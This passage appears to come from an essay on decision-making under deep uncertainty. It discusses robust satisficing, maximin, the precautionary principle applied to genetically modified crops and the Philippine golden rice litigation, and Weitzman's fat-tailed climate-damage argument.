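Some policy analysts look for an option that is good enough in many possible futures rather than the best one. Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011), in *What Makes A Good Decision?*, call this robust satisficing. Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, examine it as a rule for decisions with very long-term effects, and describe how Robalino and Lempert applied it to climate policy. Robalino and Lempert compared a carbon tax, a subsidy for energy-saving technology, and a combination of the two. A computer search found 1,611 plausible combinations of assumptions about the economy and the climate. To keep the problem manageable, they varied the five assumptions that mattered most and measured how far each policy fell short of the best one in each scenario. They found that the combination could beat the tax alone if people's preferences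 differed and if either the new technology became cheaper with scale or people learned about it by using it.

This approach is useful for finding out which assumptions a policy depends on. It is harder to use for choosing a policy, because someone has to decide what counts as good enough, and setting that standard higher can reverse the advice. If the government requires an expected value of at least zero, restricting the technology passes for every p from 1% to 10%, while allowing it fails once p exceeds about 5.2%. If the government requires at least 20, restricting never passes and allowing passes up to about 3.3%, so allowing is the more robust choice.

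Mogensen and Thorstad also worry that one can't say an option is satisfactory in more of the possible futures without measuring what share of the possibilities those futures make up. Such a measure looks very much like a probability. They think this worry may have an answer, and they compare the rule with approval voting, in which people may vote for every candidate they find acceptable. If each scenario counts as a voter, the option that is acceptable in the most scenarios wins. The comparison helps explain why one might count acceptable results and ignore small differences in quality, but the result still depends on how the analyst divides up the future, as it does when every state counts as equally likely.

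### Whether people have probabilities after all

Many economists think none of these rules is needed because Knightian uncertainty does not exist. Milton Friedman, following Savage, wrote in 1976 that we may treat people "as if they assigned numerical probabilities to every conceivable event". *Catastrophic risk, uncertainty, and agency analysis* (Phillips-Robins 2022) applies the argument to officials who regulate extreme dangers. People who say they can't estimate the probability of a terrorist attack in the New York subway tomorrow still take the subway, and wouldn't if they thought an attack was likely. It concludes that deep uncertainty is an incoherent idea in practical policymaking.

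A related argument is meant to show that people without consistent probabilities will lose money. Suppose someone will pay $60 for a ticket worth $100 if it rains and $60 for one worth $100 if it doesn't. A bookmaker who sells them both tickets collects $120 and pays out $100 whatever the weather. Such a set of bets is called a Dutch book, and people can avoid it by setting betting prices that follow the laws of probability.

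But the argument assumes that a person will take one side of every bet. Someone who uses the full set of probabilities for the urn would pay nothing for a $100 ticket on black and would want at least $66.67 to sell one. At any price in between, they decline to trade. Every bet they accept has an expected value of at least zero under every probability in the set, so no collection of these bets can guarantee a loss.

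Phillips-Robins grants that people can refuse bets, but replies that policymakers can't refuse to decide, since doing nothing is also a policy and society will bear the consequences. That is right, so uncertainty doesn't excuse ignoring the costs of either choice. But it doesn't follow that the policymaker has a single probability. A government that restricts the technology in the example might believe that p is 5%, or 50%, or it might be using the range from 1% to 10%. We can't tell which from one decision, and the urn example shows that two decisions together may be inconsistent with any single probability.

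Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, accepts that people's choices often suggest probabilities, and adds that the choices of his two Labrador retrievers do too. Knight asked whether there are objective grounds for a number, which choices cannot settle. Sunstein cites the philosopher Jon Elster, who said that one could get a political scientist to state the probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but doubted that anyone would act on it. Sunstein also asks on what basis anyone could choose between 10% and 60% for the chance that AI will cause horrific harm within 50 years.

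Phillips-Robins replies to Elster that the remedy for bad estimates is better estimates, and that cautious rules of thumb suffer from the same human biases. For many dangers that is good advice, because officials give up on estimation too soon. It is less helpful when nobody knows what would count as a better estimate. Savage's axioms require a person's probabilities to be consistent, but a person can consistently put p at one in a million or at one half. Even Al-Najjar and Weinstein, in *Rejoinder* (2009), grant that the Bayesian method, which gives every uncertain event a probability and updates it on evidence, does not explain what makes beliefs reasonable in the first place.

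In practice the two sides are closer than their language suggests. Phillips-Robins wants agencies to start from quantified costs and benefits, but not to rely on them alone when a small and uncertain chance of disaster dominates the calculation.

### Infinite risk aversion

When the philosopher John Rawls used maximin in his theory of justice, economists including John Harsanyi and Richard Musgrave objected that only someone infinitely averse to risk would choose by it. When probabilities are known, a risk-averse person gives extra weight to bad outcomes, and as the aversion grows without limit, that person's choices approach those of maximin. Someone whose aversion is finite would take the chance if the gain were large enough or the danger unlikely enough. In an example from Phillips-Robins, a regulator who followed maximin would have to reject a drug that will probably save thousands of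 lives, because it has a 0.001% chance of a serious side effect that the trials missed.

Sunstein replies that the objection relies on probabilities that maximin's defenders say we don't have. Experts have supplied a probability in the drug example, so the example does not test maximin under Knightian uncertainty. He concedes that the objection can work when the probability is known to lie within a range and every value in that range is small, such as 0.02% to 0.05%.

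The Gilboa and Schmeidler rule handles that case better than maximin. At 0.05%, the worst point of the range, allowing the technology is worth about 54 and restricting it about 14, so the government allows it. The rule separates dislike of risk, which belongs in the utility function, from doubt about the odds, which belongs in the set of probabilities, so a person with no aversion to risk can still make the usual choices about the urn. The charge of infinite risk aversion therefore applies mainly to people who use maximin when they could rule out most of the probabilities.

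Cost is a harder problem. Sunstein imagines a society facing many potential catastrophes of unknown probability, and many other serious dangers of known probability, some as high as 90%. Removing any of them is expensive. If the society follows maximin and pays to remove even one of the potential catastrophes, it may have nothing left for the dangers that are very likely. The same could happen under the Gilboa and Schmeidler rule if the society treated a wide range of probabilities as possible for each catastrophe.

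### Changing plans and avoiding information

Al-Najjar and Weinstein think the most serious problem arises when people learn something between one choice and the next. Suppose a person holds the red-or-yellow ticket and values each ticket by its lowest expected payoff. The red-or-yellow ticket is worth $33.33 and the black-or-yellow ticket $66.67, so the person pays $10 to swap the first for the second. Somebody then draws a ball from the urn and announces only whether it is yellow.

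If the ball isn't yellow, the new ticket wins on black and the old one would have won on red. The person now updates every probability in the set. The chance of red is at least one third, its value if the urn held 60 black balls. The chance of black may be zero, since the urn may have held no black balls, so the person pays another $10 to change back to the old ticket.

After two exchanges, the person holds the original ticket and is $20 poorer. If the ball was yellow, both tickets pay $100, and the person has wasted the first $10. Keeping the original ticket would have been better in every case.

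Someone who foresaw all this might try to avoid the announcement. They can hold the black-or-yellow ticket, worth $66.67, if there is no announcement, but expect to end up with the red-or-yellow bet, worth $33.33, if there is one. They would therefore pay up to $33.33 not to hear it. This conflicts with the argument for keeping options open, which relied on a planner always being able to ignore unhelpful information, because a person who can't count on ignoring it may be better off without it.

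Another solution is to make a plan and stick to it. On hearing that the ball is not yellow, the person would bet on black if a yellow ball would have paid $100, and on red if it would have paid nothing. But once yellow is ruled out, the choice between red and black is the same in both cases. If the person had earlier paid for the right to collect on yellow, that past expense would determine the bet. Al-Najjar and Weinstein regard this as the familiar error of letting sunk costs affect a decision.

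The economist Marciano Siniscalchi replied that such results are trade-offs to expect when people don't value the outcome in each state separately. In the urn, the black-or-yellow ticket was attractive because the two colors together account for exactly 60 balls. Once the person learns that the ball isn't yellow, the ticket becomes a bet on an unknown number of black balls, so the person has a reason to want something different.

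That explains the change of mind, but the person has still lost the $20. They can avoid the loss by looking ahead if they can commit to a plan, and it can't arise when there is only one choice and no later news. But a regulator that allows or restricts a technology usually expects more news. If it judges each decision by the least favorable probabilities at the time, it may spend money to impose a restriction and spend money again to lift it, even though it could have foreseen both steps.

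## Genetically modified crops and the conditions for precaution

A genetically modified crop is a plant whose genes scientists have altered in a laboratory, often by adding genes from another species. Golden rice contains added genes that make its grains produce beta-carotene, which the body converts into vitamin A. Bt eggplant makes a toxin that kills the fruit and shoot borer, a common pest. Farmers have planted modified maize and soybeans on a large scale since 1996. Opponents feared from the start that such plants would spread, breed with wild relatives and do irreversible harm, and nobody could say how likely that was.

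The philosopher Stephen Gardiner in 2006, and the statistician Nassim Taleb and his colleagues in 2014, gave quite different arguments for precaution about genetically modified crops. Farmers have now grown these crops for about thirty seasons, so we can compare the arguments with the record.

### When Rawls and Gardiner allow maximin

Gardiner built on John Rawls, who thought maximin was a poor rule in general but a reasonable one in special circumstances. Gardiner turned those circumstances into a test for public policy and added a requirement that the threat be realistic. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* lists the resulting conditions:

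- Nobody can know how likely the outcomes are, or the estimates are extremely insecure.
- The people deciding care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes.
- The outcomes under consideration are realistic, so that only credible threats count.

In Gardiner's illustration, option A will either pay you $100 or get you shot, and option B will either pay you $50 or get you a slap on the wrist. If you have no idea of the odds, B is the sensible choice, because the extra $50 matters little and being shot matters a great deal. He thought buying insurance follows the same logic. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) disputes that his principle captures what people mean by precaution, and offers a few practices from navigation as a better guide.

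Gardiner thought one could reasonably argue that genetically modified crops meet the conditions for precaution. That was plausible for a shopper in a rich country in 2006. Farmers had only about ten years of experience with the crops, nobody had a reliable estimate of the probability of slow ecological damage, and the shopper stood to gain slightly cheaper food.

It is much less plausible for golden rice. TRT World's *Philippines blocks 'genetically modified rice' production over safety fears* cites World Health Organization figures that vitamin A deficiency blinds up to 500,000 children a year, and that half of them die within twelve months of losing their sight. Nobody expected golden rice to prevent all of this, but a government in a poor country can't say that it cares little about preventing some of it. The economist Jonathan Aldred reads that condition differently, as saying that some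 outcomes are so bad that no gain could make up for them. His reading doesn't help here, because going blind in childhood is also such an outcome. Maximin also has to guarantee an acceptable minimum, which it doesn't do for these children.

### What is lost by avoiding the worst case

Sunstein objects that the argument risks being trivial. If people can remove an uncertain danger of catastrophe at almost no cost, say $1, they obviously should, and they don't need a principle to see that. But serious disputes about regulation are nearly always about precautions that cost a lot, and then the condition that people care little about the gains they give up isn't met. He gives the example of food, where strict regulation of genetically modified crops could deprive people in extreme poverty of a cheap source of nutrition.

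Sunstein allows that maximin may sometimes be good advice. He suggests that a regulator without probabilities should ask how bad the worst case is compared with the other bad outcomes, and what would be lost by choosing the option that avoids it. Suppose one option has a best outcome of 10 and a worst of −5, and another has a best of 15 and a worst of −6. Maximin favors the first. That is bad advice if the difference between −5 and −6 is trivial and 15 is much better than 10, but it may be good advice if the difference between −5 and −6 is a matter of life and death. Or suppose that allowing a technology might bring $2 billion a year in net benefits and at worst would lose $10 million. Maximin favors a ban, but Sunstein thinks a regulator might reasonably choose the option with the best possible outcome instead.

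These questions allow a rough cost-benefit analysis without probabilities, provided that people can say roughly how much worse one outcome is than another. They work well when one of the two answers is small, but with golden rice both are large. The worst case that opponents describe, a failure of the world's food supply, is far worse than the blindness that the rice might prevent, but the blindness is real and continuing. A regulator needs some idea of whether the worst case could happen to choose between them. Sunstein seems to know that his method cannot settle such a choice, because he describes the end of his essay as perhaps a "(mildly desperate) request for help" from decision theorists.

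Sunstein's earlier article *Maximin* gave four situations in which eliminating the worst case may make sense. In the first two, the worst case is either very bad and fairly likely, or unlikely but so bad that its expected harm is still high. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis already gives the right answer in both. The other two situations involve fat tails and Knightian uncertainty. For these, Sunstein warns that a ban would also remove "miracles", the small or unknown chances of enormous benefits.

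Regulators might focus on bad outcomes because they dislike unknown odds, or because they think bad outcomes deserve extra weight even when the odds are known. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) argues that the second reason is the better foundation for precaution. It also allows rules that give the worst case more weight than its probability alone would, without letting it decide everything. Such rules suit golden rice better than maximin does, because both allowing and blocking the crop could have grave outcomes.

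### The argument from ruin

In gambling and insurance, ruin is a loss after which there is no further play, so later gains can't make up for it. Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, argue that small risks of ruin are much worse than they look because people take them again and again. If each round carries a probability p of ruin and the rounds are independent, the chance of ruin at some point in n rounds is:

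1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 0.1%, the chance of ruin is about 10% after 100 rounds, 63% after 1,000 and more than 99% after 5,000. Someone who accepts the gamble once because the risk is small has the same reason to accept it next time. Taleb and colleagues conclude that we should treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if it were inevitable.

They don't apply this to every danger. A person who crosses the road may die, but the accident doesn't spread to other people, so ordinary risk management is enough. They say the same of nuclear power in small amounts, because engineers have studied its dangers closely and an accident does mainly local damage. They treat modified crops differently because the plants can spread and interbreed without anyone's control, and farmers grow the same few varieties over huge areas. By 2014, almost 90% of American maize and 94% of American soybeans were genetically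 modified. They argue that a harmful variety produced by traditional breeding tends to die out locally before it gets far, whereas a company can put a new gene into a large share of the world's crop within a few years.

The arithmetic is right if p stays the same. If the risk started at 0.1% and halved each round as people learned from experience, the total would never reach 0.2%. Repetition also doesn't raise the risk of any single approval. It matters to a regulator that expects to approve many crops, because the regulator has to consider the total risk. To keep the total for 1,000 crops at about 0.1%, it would have to hold each crop to about one in a million. That is a good reason for a very strict standard, but the regulator still has to consider how likely ruin is, because the standard is itself a probability.

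Taleb and colleagues also argue that because ruin lasts forever, its harm is infinite. Any probability above zero multiplied by an infinite harm is infinite, so no finite benefit could justify a risk of ruin, however small its probability. But if refusing modified crops also carried some tiny chance of ruin, perhaps through famine and war, refusing would have an infinite expected harm too, and the comparison would give no answer. Extinction is also an enormous but finite loss for a species that would otherwise have survived for a billion years.

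They also reply to the charge that people overreact to small probabilities, saying that this is not irrational when the harm may be much larger than standard estimates allow, because what counts is probability multiplied by harm. That is a fair point about fat-tailed dangers, but it doesn't justify how participants in the shock experiment reacted, since the shock was the same at either probability.

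The dispute about modified crops is mostly about whether they carry a risk of ruin at all. The Parrott Lab, a crop genetics group at the University of Georgia, describes the feared scenario, in which genes from a modified crop move into other crops and make them so attractive that the whole world plants them, and then a new disease destroys them and everyone starves. The group objects that this scenario ignores biological constraints. Taleb and colleagues think biologists have no special authority here, just as nobody consults a carpenter about the odds at roulette. But a probabilist can calculate those odds only because someone has already established how many slots the wheel has. Similarly, working out whether a modified plant could cause the food supply to collapse requires knowledge of plants, which the mathematics of repeated bets doesn't provide.

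They call the argument that genetically modified crops are needed to prevent famine a "red herring" and compare it to urging people to play Russian roulette to get out of poverty. They say that hunger comes from bad economic and agricultural policy, and that fortifying ordinary food with vitamins is an alternative to golden rice. The point about fortification is a good one, because a country that refuses golden rice loses only the benefit it would have brought beyond the best available substitute. That loss may be small in a country with a working fortification program and large in one without.

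### What the courts and the scientists found

Judges in the Philippines had to decide whether such fears justified stopping the crops. Greenpeace and others petitioned against field trials of Bt eggplant in 2012, and the Court of Appeals stopped the trials the next year. The Supreme Court upheld that result on December 8, 2015. Managing IP's *Philippines* reports that the Supreme Court also barred the trials permanently, struck down the government's 2002 rules on modified organisms, and temporarily halted all applications to test, grow or import such organisms until the government wrote new rules.

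According to the Asian Development Bank's case summary, *International Service for the Acquisition of Agri-Biotech Applications vs. Greenpeace Southeast Asia*, the court found three conditions for precaution present: uncertainty, the possibility of irreversible harm and the possibility of serious harm. These conditions are easier to meet than Gardiner's. They require only that harm be possible, whereas he requires a realistic threat, and they do not include the losses a ban would cause.

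After nine motions for reconsideration, the court set aside its earlier ruling in a July 2016 resolution written by Perlas-Bernabe (2016). The trials had ended and their permits had expired, so the court dismissed the case as moot without finding that the eggplant was safe.

In 2021 the Philippines became the first country to approve golden rice for commercial growing. Opponents petitioned again, and The Philippine Star (2023) reported that in April 2023 the Supreme Court issued a writ of kalikasan against both golden rice and Bt eggplant. The writ is a legal remedy that protects the constitutional right to a healthy environment. A year later the Court of Appeals revoked the permits, reasoning that conflicting scientific views and uncertainty gave rise to potentially severe threats to people and the environment. In August 2024 it limited the ruling to these two crops but, according to the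 Inquirer, still cited the lack of "full scientific certainty". PhilRice, the state institute that helped develop the rice, appealed. Manila Bulletin (2025) reported in December that the Supreme Court was still reviewing the case.

The Court of Appeals' reasoning is weak. Disagreement among scientists can leave us unsure whether a threat exists, but it doesn't create one. The wording about full certainty resembles the 1992 Rio Declaration on Environment and Development, which says that lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. That rule only prevents doubt from being an excuse to delay such measures, whereas the court used doubt as a reason to stop an activity. The court's principle is much stronger, since full certainty about safety is never available.

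The major scientific reviews have been reassuring about the genetically modified crops that farmers grow. In 2010 the European Commission summarized 25 years of research it had funded and concluded that modified organisms were not in themselves riskier than conventionally bred plants. *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2016), a review by a committee of the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, found no substantiated evidence that the crops on the market were worse for human health than conventional ones, and no conclusive evidence that they had caused environmental problems. The committee also found that weeds and insects had evolved resistance in many places, which it considered a major problem for agriculture, though this harm falls short of ruin.

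### What thirty good seasons prove

Taleb and colleagues would say that none of this proves the crops safe. Surviving a round of Russian roulette doesn't show that the gun is empty, and they think claims of safety from ruin need a very long history behind them. They are right if we count only the absence of a global disaster so far. If each season carried a 10% chance of one, the chance of thirty seasons without a disaster would be about 4%, so the record is strong evidence against a risk that high. But the chance of a clean record would be 74% if the risk were 1% a season, and 97% if it were 0.1%. Thirty good seasons are therefore almost no evidence against a risk of 0.1%, which would still be frightening over many centuries.

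For human extinction, a clean record is even weaker evidence of safety, because people can only look back on a past in which extinction hasn't happened. This also counts against one of Taleb and colleagues' own claims, that nature's small variations must be safe because life has survived trillions of them, "otherwise we would not be here". Any survivor would find a clean record, even if the variations had been risky.

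But scientists have evidence beyond the absence of disaster. They can study how far genes travel from a modified field, whether wild relatives that receive them gain any advantage, and whether people who eat the crops fall ill more often. If a catastrophe would have to develop through steps like these, evidence that the early steps do not happen, or do little harm, is much stronger than the number of seasons without disaster. Such evidence does not help rule out a danger that would appear without warning. It also applies mainly to the crops scientists have studied, such as maize and soybeans, and less to golden rice, which has a different modification and a far shorter history.

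None of this settles whether caution was a mistake in 1996. A family whose house doesn't burn down was not foolish to insure it. As in the valley example, better evidence was coming, so a pause for trials could have been the right choice given what people knew then. The same reasoning counts against keeping a ban in place once the evidence has arrived. A judge in 2024 had far more evidence than Gardiner had in 2006, and could less easily claim that the odds were unknown. Sunstein says that the modified crops example now looks "badly out of date", which he takes as a warning about applying such arguments to particular cases, not a refutation of them.

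### Catastrophes on both sides

In 2002 the philosopher Neil Manson examined a simple version of the precautionary principle, under which the mere possibility that an activity will cause a catastrophe is enough to justify stopping it. He objected that the precaution might cause a catastrophe too. Golden rice might somehow lead to a worldwide crop failure, but banning it might leave a country hungry, bring down its government and start a nuclear war. The principle would therefore forbid both growing golden rice and banning it.

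Gardiner requires a threat to be realistic in order to exclude stories like the one about nuclear war. The philosopher David Resnik, who defends a similar requirement, says that a threat is plausible when there are scientific grounds for taking it seriously, such as a precedent, an analogy or a fit with accepted theory. Sunstein objects that anyone who dismisses a threat as unrealistic is making a judgment of probability, even though the argument for maximin began by assuming that nobody could. The argument therefore applies only when the chooser knows enough about the odds to discard some threats but not enough to compare the rest. That position is coherent and probably common, but it is narrower than Knightian uncertainty about everything.

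Taleb and colleagues instead break the tie by preferring precautions that remove something from a system to precautions that add something, because any new intervention may have unexpected effects. This favors leaving out the modified rice. The argument is less convincing when removal also deprives people of food or medicine they need, because the people harmed by the precaution then have to be weighed against the people it protects.

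### Can a precautionary rule be consistent?

The philosopher Martin Peterson tried to show in 2006 that the precautionary principle conflicts with other reasonable rules of choice. In one of his versions of the principle, we should prefer whichever of two acts is less likely to lead to a fatal outcome, and rank them equally if they are equally likely to lead to one. He then added the modest requirement that, other things being equal, the less likely a bad outcome is, the better.

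The two requirements conflict if, for example, we must choose between two seeds that each carry a 1% chance of catastrophe. The old seed has a 60% chance of a poor harvest and a 39% chance of a good one, and the new seed has the reverse. Since the chance of catastrophe is the same, the principle requires us to rank the seeds equally. But a poor harvest is less likely with the new seed, so under the other requirement we should prefer it.

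Thomas Boyer-Kassem replied that Peterson's assumptions exclude the cases for which people want the precautionary principle, where nobody can compare all the probabilities or say how much worse one outcome is than another. Stewart (2025), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, showed that the conflict remains without those assumptions. His proof allows for some events that cannot be ranked by likelihood and some options that cannot be ranked by value. It requires such comparisons in only a few cases, and he thinks any plausible precautionary principle would have to resemble Peterson's version in those cases.

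A defender can escape this proof by giving up the rule about ties, as Stewart acknowledges. When two seeds are equally dangerous, we may then choose the one with the better harvests. Under this revised principle, we put the chance of catastrophe first and consider everything else only to break ties. Peterson and Stewart have further results against a version without the tie rule, but these rely on an Archimedean condition, which says roughly that a small enough increase in the chance of a terrible outcome can be worth accepting for a large enough improvement elsewhere. Someone who believes that no gain can make up for a catastrophe will reject that condition. But they then have to refuse golden rice if it raises the chance of catastrophe by one in a trillion, no matter how many children it would save from blindness, and few people would accept that.

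Gardiner's version largely avoids these results. He allows maximin only when nobody has reliable information about likelihoods, and Peterson's conditions apply only when someone can say which outcome is more likely. Once scientists can make that comparison, Gardiner's argument for maximin no longer applies, and the government has to weigh the crop's risks and benefits in the ordinary way.

### Unpleasant surprises

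The economists Simon Grant and John Quiggin defended precaution in 2013 with an argument that depends less on the worst outcome anyone can name. They compared an option whose consequences people understand well with one that depends heavily on "unknown unknowns", possibilities that nobody has thought of. If most surprises are unpleasant, an analysis based only on the known risks will underestimate the harm from the less familiar option. Precaution then means preferring the option less exposed to bad surprises.

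Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, turned this into a calculation. They add one unlabeled state to the known ones, for everything the planner has failed to imagine, and give it a weight between 0 and 1 for how seriously the planner takes it. The weights of all the states need not add up to 1, so they are not probabilities. The planner can't know how each option would turn out in the unlabeled state, but may be willing to assume limits on how much worse the unfamiliar option would do there.

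Suppose a new crop is better than the old one by a weighted total of 10 across the known states. The planner gives the unlabeled state a weight of 0.1 and thinks the new crop would do worse there by between 20 and 500. The weighted loss from surprises is then between 2 and 50. The advantage of 10 is within that range, so a planner who adds up the weighted results can't rank the crops. If the loss from a surprise were at least 200 before weighting, the weighted loss would be at least 20, and the planner should keep the old crop.

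Minimax regret still gives an answer with the wider range. If the weighted regret from keeping the old crop is at most 15, in the known state where the new one does best, and the weighted regret from planting the new crop could be as high as 50, the planner keeps the old one. As with the range of probabilities for the new technology, the most pessimistic figure determines the choice, and here that figure is a guess about something nobody has imagined. Dominitz and Manski admit that people may find it hard to give the unlabeled state any weight.

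Comparing how exposed each choice is to surprise is a better reply to Manson than appealing to the worst story one can tell, because people can often give reasons for their comparison. An untested plant that spreads by itself leaves more room for surprise than one that farmers have grown for centuries. But the reply works only if the familiar option's surprises are limited, which is doubtful for food. Taleb and colleagues illustrate the danger of relying on a single crop with the nineteenth-century potato famine, in which disease destroyed a harvest of potatoes that nobody had modified in a laboratory.

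## Climate change and fat-tailed damage

Planning for the worst case requires guessing how large the loss could be. The guess usually matters little, because enormous losses are so improbable that they add almost nothing to the average loss. But for some kinds of damage, the average depends mainly on the largest loss the planner is willing to count. Economists have argued since 2009 about whether damage from climate change is one of these kinds.

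### A loss with no average

Suppose a loss is always at least 1, and the chance that it exceeds x is 1/x. It exceeds 10 one time in ten, and 1,000 one time in a thousand. To calculate an average, cap the loss at D, so that anything larger counts as D. The average is then the area under the curve of these chances from 0 to D. The stretch from 0 to 1 contributes 1, because the loss always exceeds any number below 1, and the rest contributes the integral of 1/x:

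average loss capped at D = 1 + ln D

Here ln is the natural logarithm. Each tenfold increase in the cap adds about 2.3 to the average, so the average grows without limit as the cap rises. The table compares this loss with two others.

| Cap on the loss | Chance of exceeding x is 1/x | Chance is 1/x² | Chance falls exponentially |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.3 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 7.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
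| 1,000,000 | 14.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

In the last column, the chance of exceeding x falls by about 63% each time x rises by 1. This is a thin tail, and capping the loss at 10 barely lowers its average. The other two losses have fat tails because their chances of exceeding x fall more slowly than exponentially.

The 1/x² column shows that a fat tail alone doesn't make the average unlimited. But if the harm people suffer grows with the square of the loss, the average harm in that column is 1 + 2 ln D, which again grows without limit as D rises. With the exponential tail, the average harm never exceeds 5. Whether the average harm has a limit therefore depends on how fast harm grows with the loss compared with how fast the probability falls.

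### The dismal theorem

The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) that a small chance of extreme warming might dominate a cost-benefit analysis of climate policy. He started from climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of atmospheric carbon dioxide. In 2007 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gave a best estimate of 3°C and a likely range of 2 to 4.5°C, and said it could not exclude substantially higher values. Weitzman used 22 studies the panel cited to estimate about a 5% chance that sensitivity exceeds 7°C and about a 1% chance that it exceeds 10°C.

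Those figures leave out carbon that warming itself might release, for instance from thawing permafrost. Climate sensitivity is roughly 1.2/(1 − g), where 1.2°C is the warming without feedbacks and g is the strength of the feedbacks. A study of ice cores suggested that such releases add 0.067 to g. This raises a sensitivity of 3°C only to 3.6°C, but raises 7°C to 11.5°C and 10°C to 22.6°C. Weitzman rounded the results to a 5% chance of more than 10°C and a 1% chance of more than 20°C, spread over a couple of centuries. He called these "unbelievably crude ballpark estimates", and thought their crudeness was a reason to take them more seriously.

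His dismal theorem explains why. Let C be future consumption after climate damage, as a multiple of today's, and let y be its natural logarithm. Suppose y follows a bell curve. If people knew the curve's spread, the tail would be thin and they could calculate expected utility in the usual way. But they have to estimate the spread from limited evidence.

Uncertainty about the spread (the standard deviation) fattens the tail. Suppose the spread is equally likely to be 1 or 3. The chance of a result 6 below the center is about one in a billion if the spread is 1 and 2.3% if it is 3, so the overall chance is about 1.1%. With a single bell curve of spread 2, it would be only 0.13%. Weitzman allows the spread to take any value, with large values increasingly unlikely. After n observations, the predictions follow a distribution called Student's t, which looks much like a bell curve in the middle.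 Far from the center, its probabilities fall only in proportion to 1/|y|ⁿ⁺ᵏ, where y is the result and k represents what people knew beforehand. More data makes the tail thinner, but it stays fatter than a bell curve's however many observations there are.

The theorem also relies on marginal utility, the value of one more unit of consumption. In the utility function that economists use most, it equals C^−γ, where γ measures risk aversion. If γ is 2, one more unit is worth 10,000 times as much to people who have lost 99% of their consumption as to people today. Written in terms of y, marginal utility grows exponentially as consumption approaches zero. An exponential eventually outgrows any fixed power, however large n is, so the expected value of one guaranteed extra unit of future consumption is infinite. When γ is above 1, the expected loss of utility is infinite too.

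Weitzman did not conclude that people should spend everything they have on the climate. He made the result finite by putting a floor under consumption, which he tied to how much people would give up to reduce the chance of disaster. For an individual's death, studies suggest a value of roughly 100 times annual consumption. He thought the value for civilization must be much higher, but nobody knows how much. If λ is this value, q is the chance of the disaster and γ is 2, his equations imply that people would give up the following share of their consumption to remove the danger:

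share = qλ / (1 + qλ)

With a 0.5% chance and λ at 1,000, the share is 83%, the figure Weitzman reports. It is 33% if λ is 100 and 98% if λ is 10,000. The floor removes the infinity, but the answer now depends on λ, which is largely a guess.

The theorem is an expected utility calculation, so it doesn't neglect probability. Weitzman also thought it reduced the need for a separate rule about ambiguity in cases like this one, because unknown odds are already worse than known ones under ordinary expected utility.

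### An asteroid at any price

William Nordhaus, a Yale economist, built DICE, one of the best-known models of climate and the economy. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), he objected that the theorem needs special assumptions, including that utility falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. He gives the example of an asteroid that might destroy everyone and that we could deflect for $10 trillion. With this utility function, we should pay even if the chance of a collision were one in 10²⁰, or far smaller. No one would or should pay that much at such odds. He suggests treating near-zero consumption as extremely bad but not infinitely so.

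Robert Pindyck made a similar objection in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (2011). He argued that unlimited marginal utility makes little sense, and that with a limit, expected marginal utility is finite even if the tail is fat. A thin tail can then justify more spending than a fat one. Figures from *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2011) show how this could happen. With greenhouse gases at 700 parts per million, Weitzman's fat-tailed distribution gives a 25% chance of at least 5°C of warming, and his thin-tailed one gives 29%. For at least 10°C, the fat-tailed distribution gives 3.2% and the thin-tailed one 0.1%. If harm stopped growing at 5°C, the thin-tailed distribution would give the higher chance of the maximum harm.

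A high willingness to pay also does not require a fat tail. The 83% figure comes from a single disaster with a stated probability of 0.5%, so it is high entirely because of the size of the loss.

Weitzman replied to the first version of this criticism in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009). He agreed that nobody would pay an infinite amount, but he worried that economists can replace the infinity with a finite number in many ways, and that the number depends on obscure details of the method. Two years later he called infinity "a side show" that had distracted people from this problem.

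In *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks* (2013), Antony Millner, an economist then at the London School of Economics, thinks the objection to the utility function is the one that succeeds. He tried a function in which risk aversion fades as consumption approaches zero, so that utility and marginal utility both have limits. A parameter, ν, softens the harm near zero. In one fat-tailed example, raising ν from 0.001 to 1 changed the value of a guaranteed unit of future consumption by a factor of about 100 million, but raising it further made hardly any difference. So a limit on utility need not produce an absurdly large number, as Weitzman feared it would, but someone still has to defend the choice of ν.

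Millner also cites a proof that when utility is bounded, sufficiently improbable events cannot change which of two policies is better. We can therefore ignore the asteroid whose chance is one in 10²⁰. But the proof doesn't show that a 1% or even a 0.1% chance of disaster is small enough to ignore, because the threshold depends on the policies and on how bad the disaster would be.

### How fat is the tail?

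The critics also doubted that climate damage has the fat tail the argument requires. Millner points out that Weitzman's result depends on how one represents complete ignorance about the spread. Weitzman used a standard formula, but another standard method, which chooses the distribution with the maximum entropy, produces a thin tail. Mathematics alone therefore cannot establish that the tail is fat.

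A physical argument supports it, however. Because sensitivity is about 1.2/(1 − g), small errors in g have large effects when g is near 1. In a simple model by the climate scientists Gerard Roe and Marcia Baker, g follows a bell curve, and the chance that sensitivity exceeds some high value x falls in proportion to 1/x, as it does for the loss with no average. The model can't hold for every value of g, since a g of 1 or more would mean runaway warming, but it explains why scientists found the low end of the range easier to establish than the high end.

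Nordhaus criticized the way Weitzman combined the 22 studies. Weitzman had averaged the values that each study gave a 5% chance of exceeding. If the studies contain independent evidence, combining them should produce a narrower range than a typical study does, just as combining two polls reduces the margin of error. Weitzman answered that most of the studies were better seen as rival models than as separate observations. He said he would still find the chance of exceeding 6.4°C disturbing even if the correction lowered it from 5% to 2%.

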